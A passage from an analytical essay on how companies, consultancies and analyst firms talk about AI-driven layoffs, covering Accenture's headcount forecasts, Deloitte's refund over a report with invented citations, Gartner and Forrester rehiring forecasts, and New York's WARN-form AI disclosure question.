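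The exits were part of a six-month program that Accenture expected to cost about $865 million. The company had already recorded $615 million of that and expected about $250 million more in the next quarter. The program covered severance and the disposal of two businesses Accenture had acquired. Angie Park, the chief financial officer, expected the program to save more than $1 billion, which the company would reinvest in the business and its people.

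Sweet was franker here than Benioff had been two months earlier. But in Crawford and Sobel's model, listeners believe the unfavorable phrase because the speaker would rather not use it. Investors may welcome a plan to replace staff quickly, so an executive risks less by admitting to dismissals on an earnings call than at a staff meeting. Employees could also read the transcript, but Sweet needed to persuade investors that morning.

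### A forecast with a date on it

Accenture's headcount had just fallen from about 791,000 in May 2025 to about 779,000 in August. Channel Insider's *Accenture's Harsh AI Reality Check* (2025) reported this as 11,000 job cuts, but the figure is a net change that combines dismissals, resignations, retirements, any staff who left with a business Accenture sold, and new hires. Accenture could have dismissed far more or far fewer than that. Neither Sweet nor Park gave a number when they announced the program.

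Both executives also said that headcount would rise in fiscal 2026 (September 2025 to August 2026) in all three of the company's markets, including the US and Europe. Accenture now puts its workforce at the end of that year at about 814,000. That is about 35,000 people, or 4.5%, more than a year earlier and about 23,000 more than before the program's first exits.

The call contained other statements that anyone can compare with later results:

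| What Accenture said in September 2025 | When to check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount will rise | August 2026 | It rose from about 779,000 to about 814,000 |
| The rise will include the US and Europe | August 2026 | The *Fact Sheet* gives revenue by region but not staff |
| Revenue will grow 2% to 5%, leaving out currency movements | August 2026 | It grew 5% |
| The program will cost about $250 million more | November 2025 | It cost $308 million more |
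| Accenture will reinvest the savings in the business and its people | No date | Hard to check, because the savings mix with other money |
| Retraining is the "primary strategy" | No date | Hard to imagine what would contradict it |

The headcount forecast had a date and a published starting point, so a reader could check it with one subtraction. A wrong forecast could also have embarrassed the executives who made it, because analysts question them every three months. Securities law adds a legal risk, which the section on earnings calls covers. If headcount had fallen to 760,000, nobody at Accenture could have argued that the forecast was true in some narrower sense, as Benioff's defenders can argue about the word "replace".

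The forecast was still easier to meet than it sounded. Unlike the revenue forecast, it included no figure for the size of the rise, so one extra employee would have been enough. The company had shrunk by 1.5% in the previous quarter, so returning to the May level would have met the forecast. As usual on these calls, Accenture said it had no obligation to update anything it told investors.

Accenture could also reach the target through acquisitions, because staff of an acquired company count toward the total. Accenture (2026) reported spending $2.8 billion on acquisitions in the nine months to May. On the September call, Park expected acquisitions to add about 1.5% to revenue. If the acquired businesses earned as much per employee as the rest of Accenture, they brought in roughly 12,000 people. Even twice that number would leave about 11,000 of the 35,000 unexplained, so acquisitions probably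 weren't the only source of growth.

Sweet also had a reason to forecast growth whether or not she expected it. On the same call, a JPMorgan analyst asked whether AI would shrink the market for Accenture's work, and announcing plans to hire signals to investors that demand is strong. But she knew that an overly optimistic forecast would look wrong within a year, a risk that an executive doesn't take by calling AI human-centered.

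### Retraining most people and dismissing some

Accenture's defense is that a responsible employer retrains as many people as it can and parts with the rest. In *Accenture's Julie Sweet blew up 50 years of company history* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Sweet says "some people will not make the journey," though she thinks leaders have a duty to close the gap where they can. By September 2025 the company had trained more than 550,000 people, about 70% of its staff, in the basics of generative AI. It spends about $1 billion a year on staff development. Employees now need to be fluent in AI to be promoted, and Sweet says the company gave them long notice and plenty of training first.

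Sweet also told investors that when AI makes a project cheaper, clients spend the savings on the next item on a list that is "truly virtually unlimited". If she is right, Accenture needs its retrained staff for the next project, so a promise to retrain them is self-committing in Farrell and Rabin's sense. Salesforce had this kind of backlog in sales but not in support. Accenture's fiscal 2026 results fit her argument, since revenue and headcount grew at nearly the same rate.

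The defense is partly reasonable. A firm that kept everyone, including people whose skills no client would pay for, would have less money to train the others. The promise also had some value for a typical employee. If the average severance payment was between $30,000 and $100,000, the $308 million that Accenture recorded in the autumn of 2025, mainly for severance, would cover roughly 3,000 to 10,000 departures, or about 1% of staff. Salesforce's support department lost a far larger share.

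But "we retrain most people and dismiss some" is compatible with almost any number of dismissals, whether 5% of Accenture's staff or 20%. Rising headcount doesn't show how many people were dismissed either, because a company can dismiss some people while hiring others. Accenture's *First Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2025) reports nearly 784,000 staff, about 5,000 more than in August, for the same quarter in which the company recorded the $308 million. The full program came to $923 million.

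Training figures are weak evidence about who keeps a job. Staff spent about 8 million hours on training in that quarter, or about ten hours each, which is enough to learn a new tool but rarely enough to change occupation. The number of AI and data specialists rose from 40,000 in fiscal 2023 to 77,000 two years later, but the total doesn't separate retrained employees from new hires and people who arrived through acquisitions. Accenture would also want a workforce that knows AI even if it planned deep cuts, because clients pay for that knowledge. The training spending is an installment cost in Quek's terms, but an employer could find it worthwhile whether or not it meant to keep its staff.

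Sweet also points to Accenture's place on a list of the world's best workplaces, where it ranked fourth in 2025. The ranking relies on a survey of Accenture's whole workforce, which is better than surveying a sample. But employees can't answer surveys conducted after they are dismissed.

The promise to reinvest the savings is harder still to test. For fiscal 2026, Accenture planned to return at least $9.3 billion to shareholders, $1 billion more than the year before, although it expected to generate less free cash flow. It also forecast a slightly higher profit margin. Because money from different sources can't be told apart, these figures don't show that the severance savings went to shareholders, and Accenture can always say that it spent the savings on its people.

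Accenture could answer most of these doubts with three figures: how many of the people it dismissed had first been offered retraining, how long they had to complete it, and how many similar employees finished it and stayed. Sweet said her judgment about who could not retrain rested on the company's "experience", so Accenture probably has some of these figures. If most of the people who left had turned down a serious offer of retraining, publishing the figures would support her defense better than another total of training hours.

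The economic argument for retraining may also be getting weaker. *Accenture CEO* (Fairfield, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company planned to add staff in every market in fiscal 2027, including entry-level staff, but at a slower rate, because AI had raised revenue per employee. Annual revenue divided by year-end headcount rose about 2%, from $89,500 to $91,200, mostly because of currency movements. That probably understates the gain, because headcount was still only about 786,000 in April and many of the new people had little time to bring in revenue. If the gains grow, Accenture will need fewer people for each new project, and retraining will pay off less often.

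### Fees that depend on results

Clients worry about whether Accenture's advice is good, which is a separate question from whether it keeps its word to its own staff. Consultancies usually get paid before anyone knows, and most of the harm from bad advice falls on the client and its workers.

A consultancy can take on part of that cost by accepting a fee that depends on the result. Suppose sound consultancies succeed on 80% of projects and weak ones on 40%, and either can earn a flat fee of 100 elsewhere. If a client pays only for success, the sound firm accepts a fee above 125, because 80% of 125 is 100, while the weak firm accepts only above 250. Only the sound firm accepts a fee between 125 and 250, so such a fee separates the two, as the right penalty separated keepers from cutters.

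The method depends on the consultant's work having a large effect on the result. If the economy and the client's own management matter so much that sound firms succeed 65% of the time and weak ones 55%, the fee has to be between about 154 and 182. A client that doesn't know these probabilities exactly could easily set a fee outside that range.

Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, examine this problem in detail. They are economists, and their concern is how to motivate a consultant whose effort the client can't see. The client can observe only the inputs, such as hours worked, and the outcome, and both are imperfect guides to effort. In their model, the part of the fee that varies should depend more on the more reliable guide:

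weight on outcome ÷ weight on inputs = noise in inputs ÷ noise in outcome

Noise here means variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the noise is 100 for hours and 400 for the outcome, with 144 of the 400 coming from imprecise measurement and 256 from other influences on the result, such as the state of the market. The outcome should then determine 20% of the variable pay. An AI system that records results perfectly removes the 144, but this raises the outcome's share only to 28%.

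AI also makes hours a noisier measure, because a report that once took a team several weeks may now take one person an afternoon, and the client can't tell which happened. If the noise in hours rises to 400, the outcome's share rises to 61%. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos conclude that AI makes hourly billing less sensible, but that the difficulty of crediting a result to the consultant limits how far fees can depend on outcomes. They expect many contracts to combine a fixed base with a variable part. McKinsey, another large consultancy, has disclosed that about a quarter of its global fees now depend on outcomes.

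Accenture has an interest in this subject. It has given a gift to Brynjolfsson's lab at Stanford, and the two economists spoke informally with three of its executives. The economists disclose both facts and say that Accenture had no right to review the paper. Their conclusions follow from the model and its assumptions, which readers can check.

About 60% of Accenture's own work in fiscal 2025 was at a fixed price, up about ten percentage points in three years. A fixed price protects the client if the work takes longer than planned, but Accenture earns the same whether or not the client's staff are better off afterward. It also gives Accenture more reason to put fewer people on each project. When a firm bills by the hour, AI that halves the hours halves the revenue, but at a fixed price the firm keeps the savings until the client negotiates a lower price. Most clients can cancel at short notice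 with little or no penalty, which gives Accenture a reason to keep them satisfied but doesn't return what they have already paid.

A consultancy whose fee depends on cutting costs has an incentive to favor dismissals, which are one of the quickest ways to cut them. A consultancy that tells clients their people will move to higher-value work could accept a bonus for each retrained worker who still works for the client a year later in a better-paid job. It would probably insist on a small bonus, because the client decides whom to keep. If it refused any such bonus, it would be admitting that it has little control over what happens to the workers.

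### Deloitte's refund

Refunds and warranties avoid part of this difficulty when they cover something the consultant fully controls, such as whether the sources in a report exist. The Australian government learned the value of this in 2025. Its employment department had hired Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, for about A$440,000 to independently review the system that penalizes unemployed people who miss obligations such as appointments. The department published the report in July.

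Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. That October, the Associated Press reported that he had found about 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong. A corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI system, which the first version had not mentioned. Deloitte agreed to repay only the final installment of its fee, though the department said the corrections left the report's substance and recommendations unchanged.

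Deloitte paid for its mistake through the refund, but only after an outsider with the right expertise had read the footnotes. Suppose that checking the references costs a consultancy A$20,000 in staff time, and that outsiders discover one bad report in 20. Refunding half of a A$440,000 fee then costs an average of A$11,000 per bad report, so it is cheaper to skip the check. Even a full refund costs only A$22,000 on average, barely more than the check. The newspaper coverage around the world may well have hurt Deloitte more than the refund did.

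A client would learn more from a refund agreed in advance. A consultancy could promise to return the whole fee if anyone finds an invented source within a year, and pay the finder a reward to make discovery more likely. For a careful firm with a 1% chance of such an error, the promise would cost at most A$4,400 per report on average, before the reward. For a careless firm with a 50% chance, it could cost A$220,000. The careful firm can easily afford the promise, while the careless firm has to start checking its footnotes or explain to the client why it won't make the same promise.

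## Gartner and Forrester: forecasts that employers will regret cutting staff

The analyst firms Gartner and Forrester have both recently forecast that many employers who cut staff because of AI will take people back. Forecasts are a large part of what both firms sell, and nobody can check one until its date arrives, whereas a reader could look up the false references in Deloitte's report. Workers could easily hear these forecasts as reassurance from a neutral expert.

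### What Gartner forecast

On September 9, 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that by 2029 employers will have to rehire 30% of the workers they dismissed and replaced with AI, often at much higher cost. Tori Paulman, a Gartner analyst, said executives would come to see "believing that work automation was the point" as their greatest mistake. She said the real opportunity was "workforce amplification", meaning using AI to make staff more capable. Gartner argued that cuts drain a company's knowledge and that competition for workers will be stiff. It gave no survey or method for the 30% figure.

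Seven weeks later, Gartner (2026) repeated the forecast, but now said that people "will be rehired" rather than "will need to be". It also added a condition to the headline: "if Organizations Don't Overhaul Workforce Planning". This time Gartner cited a survey of 297 heads of human resources, but the survey was about workforce planning, which only 19% of their organizations did effectively. The release also introduced a Gartner framework for improving workforce planning. Because of the condition, Gartner can say that employers took its advice if only 10% of these workers are back by 2029.

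The closest public evidence is an analysis by Visier, which sells workforce software. It used data covering 2.4 million employees, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). HRD's *When AI redundancies backfire* reports that employers rehired 5.3% of the people they had let go, so Gartner's forecast is almost six times the ordinary rate. AI layoffs may go wrong more often than others. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, for example, cut 45 customer service roles after introducing a voice bot, then admitted that it still needed them. But Gartner has not publicly explained why the rate should be so much higher.

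A related forecast sounds bolder but is easier to meet. In February, Gartner (2026) forecast that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. The forecast counts companies, so one that dismissed 1,000 people and took back five would count toward that half. If half of the companies rehire and all cuts are the same size, those companies must take back 60% of the people they dismissed for 30% of all dismissed workers to be rehired.

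### Where Forrester's 55% comes from

In *Predictions 2026*, a blog post from the autumn of 2025, Forrester expected half of "AI-attributed layoffs to be quietly reversed", with the jobs returning "offshore or at lower wages". By January, it had raised the estimate to "over half" in *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*. Forrester explained neither the figure nor the change.

The better-known claim, that 55% of employers regret AI layoffs, comes from a report that Forrester reserves for paying clients, and it appears in neither announcement. ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* gives the figure as 55% of companies that had cut staff in favor of automation. Forrester's public announcements don't say how many people answered, who they were or what they were asked.

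The same number had appeared several months earlier in Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025). Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, commissioned a survey of 1,163 senior leaders. It found that 39% had made employees redundant because of AI, and that 55% of those leaders admitted making wrong decisions about those redundancies. That is about 250 people, or 21% of everyone surveyed, so Orgvue's headline overstates the result. Forrester may have taken its number from this survey or found the same one in its own research.

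Admitting a wrong decision is also different from regretting the layoffs, since a manager may think the wrong people were dismissed but still be glad to have cut that many jobs. Results from other surveys vary widely. The outplacement firm Careerminds asked 600 human resources leaders who had overseen layoffs, and nine in ten regretted AI-driven layoffs, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* (2026). In some of the studies that TechSpot summarizes, only about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or expressed regret.

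Companies have used the 55% figure in their marketing anyway. Harver's *Why 55% of Employers Now Regret AI-Driven Layoffs* uses it to promote the company's employee skills tests, and cites a news article as the source instead of Forrester's report.

### Earlier forecasts that have come due

Both firms made forecasts about automation and jobs for 2025, which can now be checked. At a Gartner conference in October 2014, the firm's research director, Peter Sondergaard, predicted that software, robots and "smart machines" would take over one in three jobs by 2025 (Barajas, 2014, *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025*). American employers had about 140 million people on their payrolls at the time, and over 15 million more by the end of 2025. If software and robots had taken a third of the original jobs, employers would have had to create more than 60 million others in eleven years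 to reach that total, which did not happen. More recently, Gartner (2025) has said there will be no "jobs apocalypse", though it expects "jobs chaos" from 2028 or 2029.

Forrester was more careful in 2015. It forecast that automation would eliminate 16% of US jobs by 2025 and create 9%, for a net loss of 7%, or nearly 11 million jobs. It offered this as a correction to a popular study that put nearly half of jobs at risk, and its forecast was closer to the truth than that study's or Gartner's. But it was still probably wrong, because the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job rose from about 77% to more than 80% over the decade. Forrester could reply that it was forecasting only the effect of automation and that growth elsewhere hid the losses, which nobody can disprove.

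In a third forecast, Forrester analyst J. P. Gownder predicted in 2015 that a quarter of all job tasks would move to robots, software or customer self-service by 2019 (*Robots Won't Steal All The Jobs*). This forecast was impossible to check because no statistical agency measures the share of tasks that people do.

Forrester has since forecast similar losses for later dates. In 2017 it predicted that automation would displace 24.7 million US jobs and add 14.9 million by 2027, a net loss of 9.8 million. In January 2026 it forecast a loss of 10.4 million jobs by 2030, although it may not have counted in the same way each time. Gownder coauthored the 2026 forecast. Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* says that predictions about AI and job losses have long "run aground on the rocky shores of reality", and gives the example of AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction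 about radiologists. The post does not mention Forrester's own forecast for 2025, which had just come due.

### Why experts shade their forecasts

Unlike most of the other speakers in these cases, forecasters may have no stake in whether employers keep their staff, but they do want to look well informed. In *Reputational Cheap Talk* (2006), the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen studied how this desire can undermine honesty.

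Suppose clients think there is an 80% chance that employers will reverse most AI layoffs, and an analyst researches the question. A good analyst's research is right 90% of the time and a poor analyst's 50%. Neither she nor her clients know which kind she is, so they consider both equally likely, which makes her research right 70% of the time on average. If her research suggests there will be few reversals, she should lower the clients' 80% estimate to 63%.

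Clients who take an analyst's report at face value and later see what happens raise their belief that she is a good analyst from 50% to 64% if she was right and lower it to 17% if she was wrong. When her research contradicts what they already believe, reporting it honestly leaves that figure at 34% on average, because she will probably turn out to be wrong, while reporting the opposite leaves it at 47%. She therefore tells clients what they already believe, and they never hear the evidence against it. She has reason to be honest only if their starting belief about the outcome lies between 30% and 70%.

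The incentive is worse if clients never learn whether her forecast came true, because they can then judge her only by how plausible she sounds. In the example, agreeing with them raises her standing to 60% and disagreeing lowers it to 34%, whatever her research found. She therefore has a reason to agree whenever they lean even slightly one way. Concern for reputation keeps a forecaster honest only if clients can observe the outcome, and even then imperfectly.

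In a companion paper, *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen add that clients who understand the incentive will not be misled on average, but will get vague forecasts. They also describe the opposite temptation, which arises when only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize. Forecasters then exaggerate their differences from one another, because being right along with everyone else wins little. Sondergaard's conference speech predicting that machines would take a third of all jobs looks more like this kind of forecast, though he may well have believed it.

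### Who pays, and what a mistake costs

Gartner (2026) describes itself as a partner to senior executives and to technology providers, so it sells to both sides of the market. On its website (2026), it offers buyers help negotiating with vendors and offers vendors exhibition space at its conferences. Forrester also has clients on both sides.

Advice to keep staff and give them AI suits both groups, because an executive who takes it still buys the software. In May, Gartner announced that AI layoffs do not deliver returns, and in the same release it forecast that spending on AI agent software would rise from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $206.5 billion in 2026. Gartner has some evidence for its advice. Fortune (2026) covered its survey of 350 executives, in which 80% reported workforce reductions, but the reductions had no link to higher returns. The survey measured returns, so it can't show how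 many people employers will rehire.

Both firms also publish things that some clients would rather not read. Forrester forecast that human resources departments, which buy this kind of research, could lose up to half their staff. It also said that nine in ten clients who ask how to replace staff with AI have no finished application to do the work.

A wrong forecast does these firms little harm. Clients decide whether to renew their subscriptions long before a forecast for 2029 comes due, and by then the executive who read it may have changed jobs. In some of its annual *Predicts* reports, Gartner has reviewed one earlier forecast that came true and one that missed. That is commendable, but clients can't work out a success rate from two examples the firm chose.

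### Making the forecasts scorable

Layoffs due to AI are hard to count, as New York State's experience with asking employers will show. Fortune reports that employers attributed 49,135 layoffs to AI in the first four months of 2026, but Gartner and Forrester both doubt such attributions. Gartner (2026) attributed only 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 to AI making workers more productive. If someone scoring the forecasts counted only layoffs of that kind, so few people would qualify that a handful of large employers could decide the result. Forrester's phrase "AI-attributed" is better because a scorer can check it against what the company announced.

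If a company blamed AI for cuts it made to save money, it may later rehire only because business has picked up. A forecast of rehiring would then come true, but that wouldn't show that AI can't do the work.

Reversals are also hard to count. Two fair-minded people could disagree about whether Salesforce laid off the 4,000 support staff it no longer has, and about whether its later plan to hire graduates for other work counts as a reversal. Forrester's forecast is even harder to check because it predicts that employers will reverse the cuts "quietly". The forecast's title implies a deadline at the end of 2026, but Forrester has named no data that would show whether it came true.

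Tighter wording would remove most of these problems:

| Published claim | What it leaves open | A version that someone could score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of people replaced by AI will be rehired by 2029 | Who rehires them, and who decides that AI replaced them | Of the people US companies dismissed in 2025 and 2026 in layoffs they publicly attributed to AI, 30% will have returned to the same employer's payroll by December 31, 2029 |
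| Half of companies will rehire for similar work by 2027 | How many people, and what counts as similar | Half of those companies will refill at least a quarter of the lost positions, in the same occupational category, by December 31, 2027 |
| Half of AI-attributed layoffs will be quietly reversed | The deadline, and whether contractors count | Within two years of each announcement, employers and their contractors will have refilled half the positions, in any country |
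| 55% of employers regret AI layoffs | The question and the people who answered it | The same figure, published with the exact question, the sample and the number of employers that had made cuts |

Payroll data like Visier's could settle the first of these. The forecaster should also attach a probability, so that clients can grade the forecast with the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. On average, a forecaster scores best by reporting the probability she believes. The analyst who privately believes 63% expects a score of about 0.23 if she says so, and 0.26 if she repeats her clients' 80%.

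### Why lower-paid rehiring is no comfort

Forrester expects employers to reverse half of AI layoffs, but it says many of the jobs will go to people other than those who lost them. In a client report quoted by ITPro, the firm expects employers to hire low-cost "ghost workers" to do work that customers believe AI is doing. It cites Amazon's checkout-free shops, where it says workers in India did much of the job, a description Amazon disputes. TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* observes that the worker, not the employer, bears the cost of such a correction.

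Forrester's forecast about pay is also hard to reconcile with Gartner's warning to executives that rehiring will often cost significantly more, which is a reason not to cut staff. If Forrester is right about pay, cutting could still be profitable for a company that finds out it went too far. Suppose an employer dismisses 100 people who earn $60,000 each, discovers that the software can't do the work alone, and hires 50 people abroad at $25,000. Forrester could count half the layoff as reversed, even though the payroll would have fallen from $6 million to $1.25 million and none of the 100 would have been offered a job.

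## New York's layoff form: what companies say when the state asks about AI

To check Gartner's or Forrester's forecasts, someone has to decide which layoffs AI caused. New York State has tried to find out by asking employers on a form they must file before a mass layoff. In the first 21 months after the state added the question, no employer cited AI.

### How the form works

New York's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give 90 days' notice before they close a plant or lay off many people at once. According to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025), an employer must file if it lays off 250 or more full-time employees within 30 days, or as few as 25 if they make up at least 33% of the staff at one site. Smaller cuts usually don't appear on the form, and neither do jobs that disappear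 when someone resigns and isn't replaced.

In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul directed the state labor department to collect more information from employers that file layoff notices. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned that same week that employers might be reluctant to admit when AI had caused job losses. The department added its question in March. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and a second screen then asks whether the technology was AI or something else, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are* (2025).

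By February 2026 the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none of the notices gave AI as a reason (Government Technology, *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*). The employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had talked about adopting AI tools (HR Grapevine, *WARN filings*, 2026). Employers blamed the economy, lost contracts, bankruptcy, the sale of the business or a move. On December 3, 2026, Giella reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that still no notice had cited AI.

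### What Challenger counts

The best-known national figure is very different. It comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month the firm publishes a tally of the job cuts that US-based employers have announced. Employers cited AI for 142,393 of those cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

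The *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 692,510 total announced job cuts through November 2026, down from 1,170,821 in the same period a year earlier, so AI's share rose from under 5% to 21%.

Challenger's staff work from company announcements and state labor departments' layoff data, according to the exchange operator CME Group (2026). They also sort the cuts by the employer's stated reason, and have included AI as a category since 2023. They count planned cuts as soon as an employer announces them, even if the jobs will last for years. In November 2026, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest total since at least 2012, and P&G's plan probably accounts for many of them.

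The recorded location of a cut is also approximate. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report November 2025* (2025) explains that the firm lists cuts either where they happen or at the company's headquarters. Ohio, where P&G is based, led all states in November 2026 with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year before, but many of those jobs may be elsewhere. Challenger's total for New York could include people who work in Texas for a company based in Manhattan, whom the state's form would not cover.

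CME Group (2023) adds that the tally mixes layoffs with jobs that employers won't refill when people leave, and misses jobs cut in small batches over a long period. The New York form covers only upcoming job losses in New York that are large enough to require a notice. A company could truthfully blame AI for 10,000 cuts over four years and also file a New York notice about 300 people whose office is closing because the lease ran out. So the tally's 142,393 and the form's zero could both be correct.

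Still, the gap is large enough to need explaining. If AI had caused the same share of layoffs in New York as employers nationwide attributed to AI in 2025, about 1,300 of the 28,300 workers would have lost their jobs to it.

### Perhaps AI did not cause these layoffs

The employers may have told the truth. Challenger's AI cuts are spread unevenly across months, which suggests that a few big companies made most of them. In May 2026 alone, employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts, more than a quarter of the 11-month total. A state could easily receive hundreds of notices without hearing from any of those companies.

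If 1% of the employers that file have dismissed people because of AI, and all of them answer truthfully, the chance that none of 162 employers ticks the box is about one in five (0.99^162). If the true share is 5%, the chance is about one in 4,000. Honest answers could therefore plausibly produce no ticks if AI rarely causes mass layoffs, but not if it causes one in 20 of them. Gartner's figure of 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 is also consistent with AI rarely causing them, although it counts people and not employers.

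Even if everyone answered honestly, the form would miss unfilled vacancies like those in Salesforce's support department.

This explanation has weakened. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in December 2026 that consumer products makers and insurers, not only technology companies, had begun to cite AI. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record. If the reasons companies give in public are roughly right, at least a few should have ticked the AI box on New York's form by now.

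But some of those reasons may be AI washing, and Challenger's tally would still count those layoffs as AI cuts. If that is common, the form is more accurate than the tally, and the companies misled investors and reporters rather than the state.

### Perhaps the question is unclear

Lawyers disagree about what the form requires. Gutstein and Uddin describe the box as mandatory. But the legislature never amended the WARN Act to include the question, and National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) notes that employers may therefore wonder whether they have to answer. Employers also have no definition of "technological innovation or automation", and may not know whether the department means the only cause of the layoffs or one of several.

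Those doubts matter in ordinary cases. Suppose a bank gives its analysts an AI tool, finds a year later that teams of eight can do the work of ten, and cuts a fifth of the staff during a bad quarter. Its human resources department could honestly give "economic circumstances" as the reason. Or suppose a software company dismisses 400 people to free up money for AI chips. It made the cut because of AI, but AI does none of the work those people did.

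If employers were only confused by the question, however, their answers would vary. Suppose AI contributed to the layoffs at 10% of the 162 employers, or about 16 companies, and each had an even chance of reading the question as covering its case. The chance that all 16 would leave the box blank is one in 65,536. For vagueness to explain why no employer checked the box, nearly all those in doubt must have decided to leave it blank, which they would do only if that were the more comfortable answer.

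### Perhaps a wrong answer costs nothing

Leaving the box blank is the more comfortable answer because it attracts no attention. Reporters have been waiting since 2025 for the first company to tell New York State, by ticking the box, that it replaced workers with AI.

An employer that wrongly answers no takes little risk. The legislature did not amend the WARN Act, so the act has no specific penalty for a wrong answer to this question. A general law against false statements to the government might apply, but prosecutors would have to prove that the employer knew AI had contributed to the layoffs, and the evidence would be in internal plans that the labor department doesn't see. The employer could also argue that the question is unclearly worded.

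An employer whose layoffs AI did cause will admit it only if

chance of detection × penalty > cost of admitting it

Suppose the company would pay $1 million to avoid the headlines and the anger of its remaining staff, and falsely leaving the AI question blank has a one in 50 chance of being discovered. The penalty would have to exceed $50 million to deter this. With no penalty, the company gains by leaving it blank however likely discovery is, unless exposure would be embarrassing enough to outweigh the gain.

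The fact that no company has ticked the box also discourages others from doing so. If ten already had, an eleventh would barely be newsworthy and would face less harm from the admission than the first. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether the answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

Companies that want investors to admire their use of AI have a reason to report AI layoffs, which is some evidence against the idea that employers are hiding them. Such a company could tick the form's AI box and quote its own filing as proof. If it leaves the box blank, perhaps investors don't read layoff notices, so the proof would be worth little, or perhaps the company's boast about AI is false.

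### Perhaps investors and the state hear different stories

Farrell and Gibbons's *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) applies here. It models a speaker who can address two listeners separately or make one public statement to both.

A company that has just announced layoffs knows whether AI caused them or sales were weak. It can blame either. Suppose the effects of being believed when it blames AI are as follows:

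| | If AI did cause the layoffs | If weak sales did |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from investors | 6 | 2 |
| Loss from the public and the state | 4 | 4 |
| Net effect of one statement to both | +2 | −2 |

A company gains more from investors believing its story when the story is true, because later profits will confirm it, while a false story holds up the share price only until the next disappointing results. Bad press, anxious staff and possible regulation do the same harm whether or not the story is true.

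If the company speaks only to investors, it blames AI whether or not AI was the cause, since 6 and 2 are both gains. If it speaks only to the state, it always blames sales, so neither audience learns anything. But if it must make one statement that both will hear, it blames AI only when AI was the cause. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

Whether the company is honest depends on the payoffs, though. If a false AI story is worth 5 with investors instead of 2, the company will always blame AI in public, which is AI washing. If the loss from the public's reaction is 7, it will never blame AI, even when AI was responsible.

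Earnings calls and layoff notices are both public, but few investors read layoff notices, and a labor department has little reason to read earnings transcripts. Unless someone compares the two, any inconsistency between what a company says in each will go unnoticed.

UPS gave an early example of the two messages, a year before New York added its question. In early 2024 its chief executive, Carol Tomé, said new technologies including AI had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's 116-year history. Fortune (2024) reported that a spokesperson later said AI was not replacing workers, and that executives on the earnings call had not explicitly connected AI to the permanent layoffs.

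Nobody appears to have documented a company that publicly blamed AI for particular New York layoffs and then left the form's AI box blank for the same layoffs. Amazon comes closest. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in June 2025 that he expected AI to reduce the corporate workforce over the next few years. But when the company announced about 14,000 corporate cuts that October, he told investors that they were not really driven by AI, at least not yet. An unticked box is consistent with that explanation. Entrepreneur has linked to a headline saying that Morgan Stanley was replacing some workers with AI, but that is not a statement by the bank. The evidence that companies tell the state and investors different things is therefore still circumstantial.

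All four explanations can be partly true. Most likely, AI caused few of the New York layoffs in 2025 and somewhat more in 2026, and employers with a borderline case had strong reasons to leave the box blank. The count of zero is good evidence that employers don't want to tick the box, but weak evidence about how many jobs AI has replaced.

### Do the newer laws make a false answer costly?

Other legislators have written their own versions of the question:

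| Measure | What employers report | Who handles the reports | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's form, since March 2025 | Whether technology contributed to a mass layoff, and which technology | State labor department | None written for this question |
| California's SB 951, from July 2027 | AI or automation as the cause of a mass layoff, relocation or termination | State employment department, which will publish quarterly totals | The existing penalties for faulty layoff notices |
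| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, since October 2026 | Whether layoffs in a WARN notice have a connection to AI or other technological change | State officials who receive the notices | None mentioned in Giella's account |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act, passed but apparently unsigned | Jobs and hours lost or gained because of AI, and vacancies left unfilled because of it | State labor department, which would publish an annual analysis | Up to $500 a day for filing late |
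| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, still a bill | AI-related layoffs at companies and federal agencies | US Department of Labor, which would compile a public report | None mentioned in Giella's account |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on September 30, 2026. It adds AI disclosures to the state's layoff notices but doesn't change the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). The law may still have more force than New York's form, because California already lets workers who didn't receive a proper notice claim up to 60 days' pay, and a proper notice will now have to include the AI disclosure.

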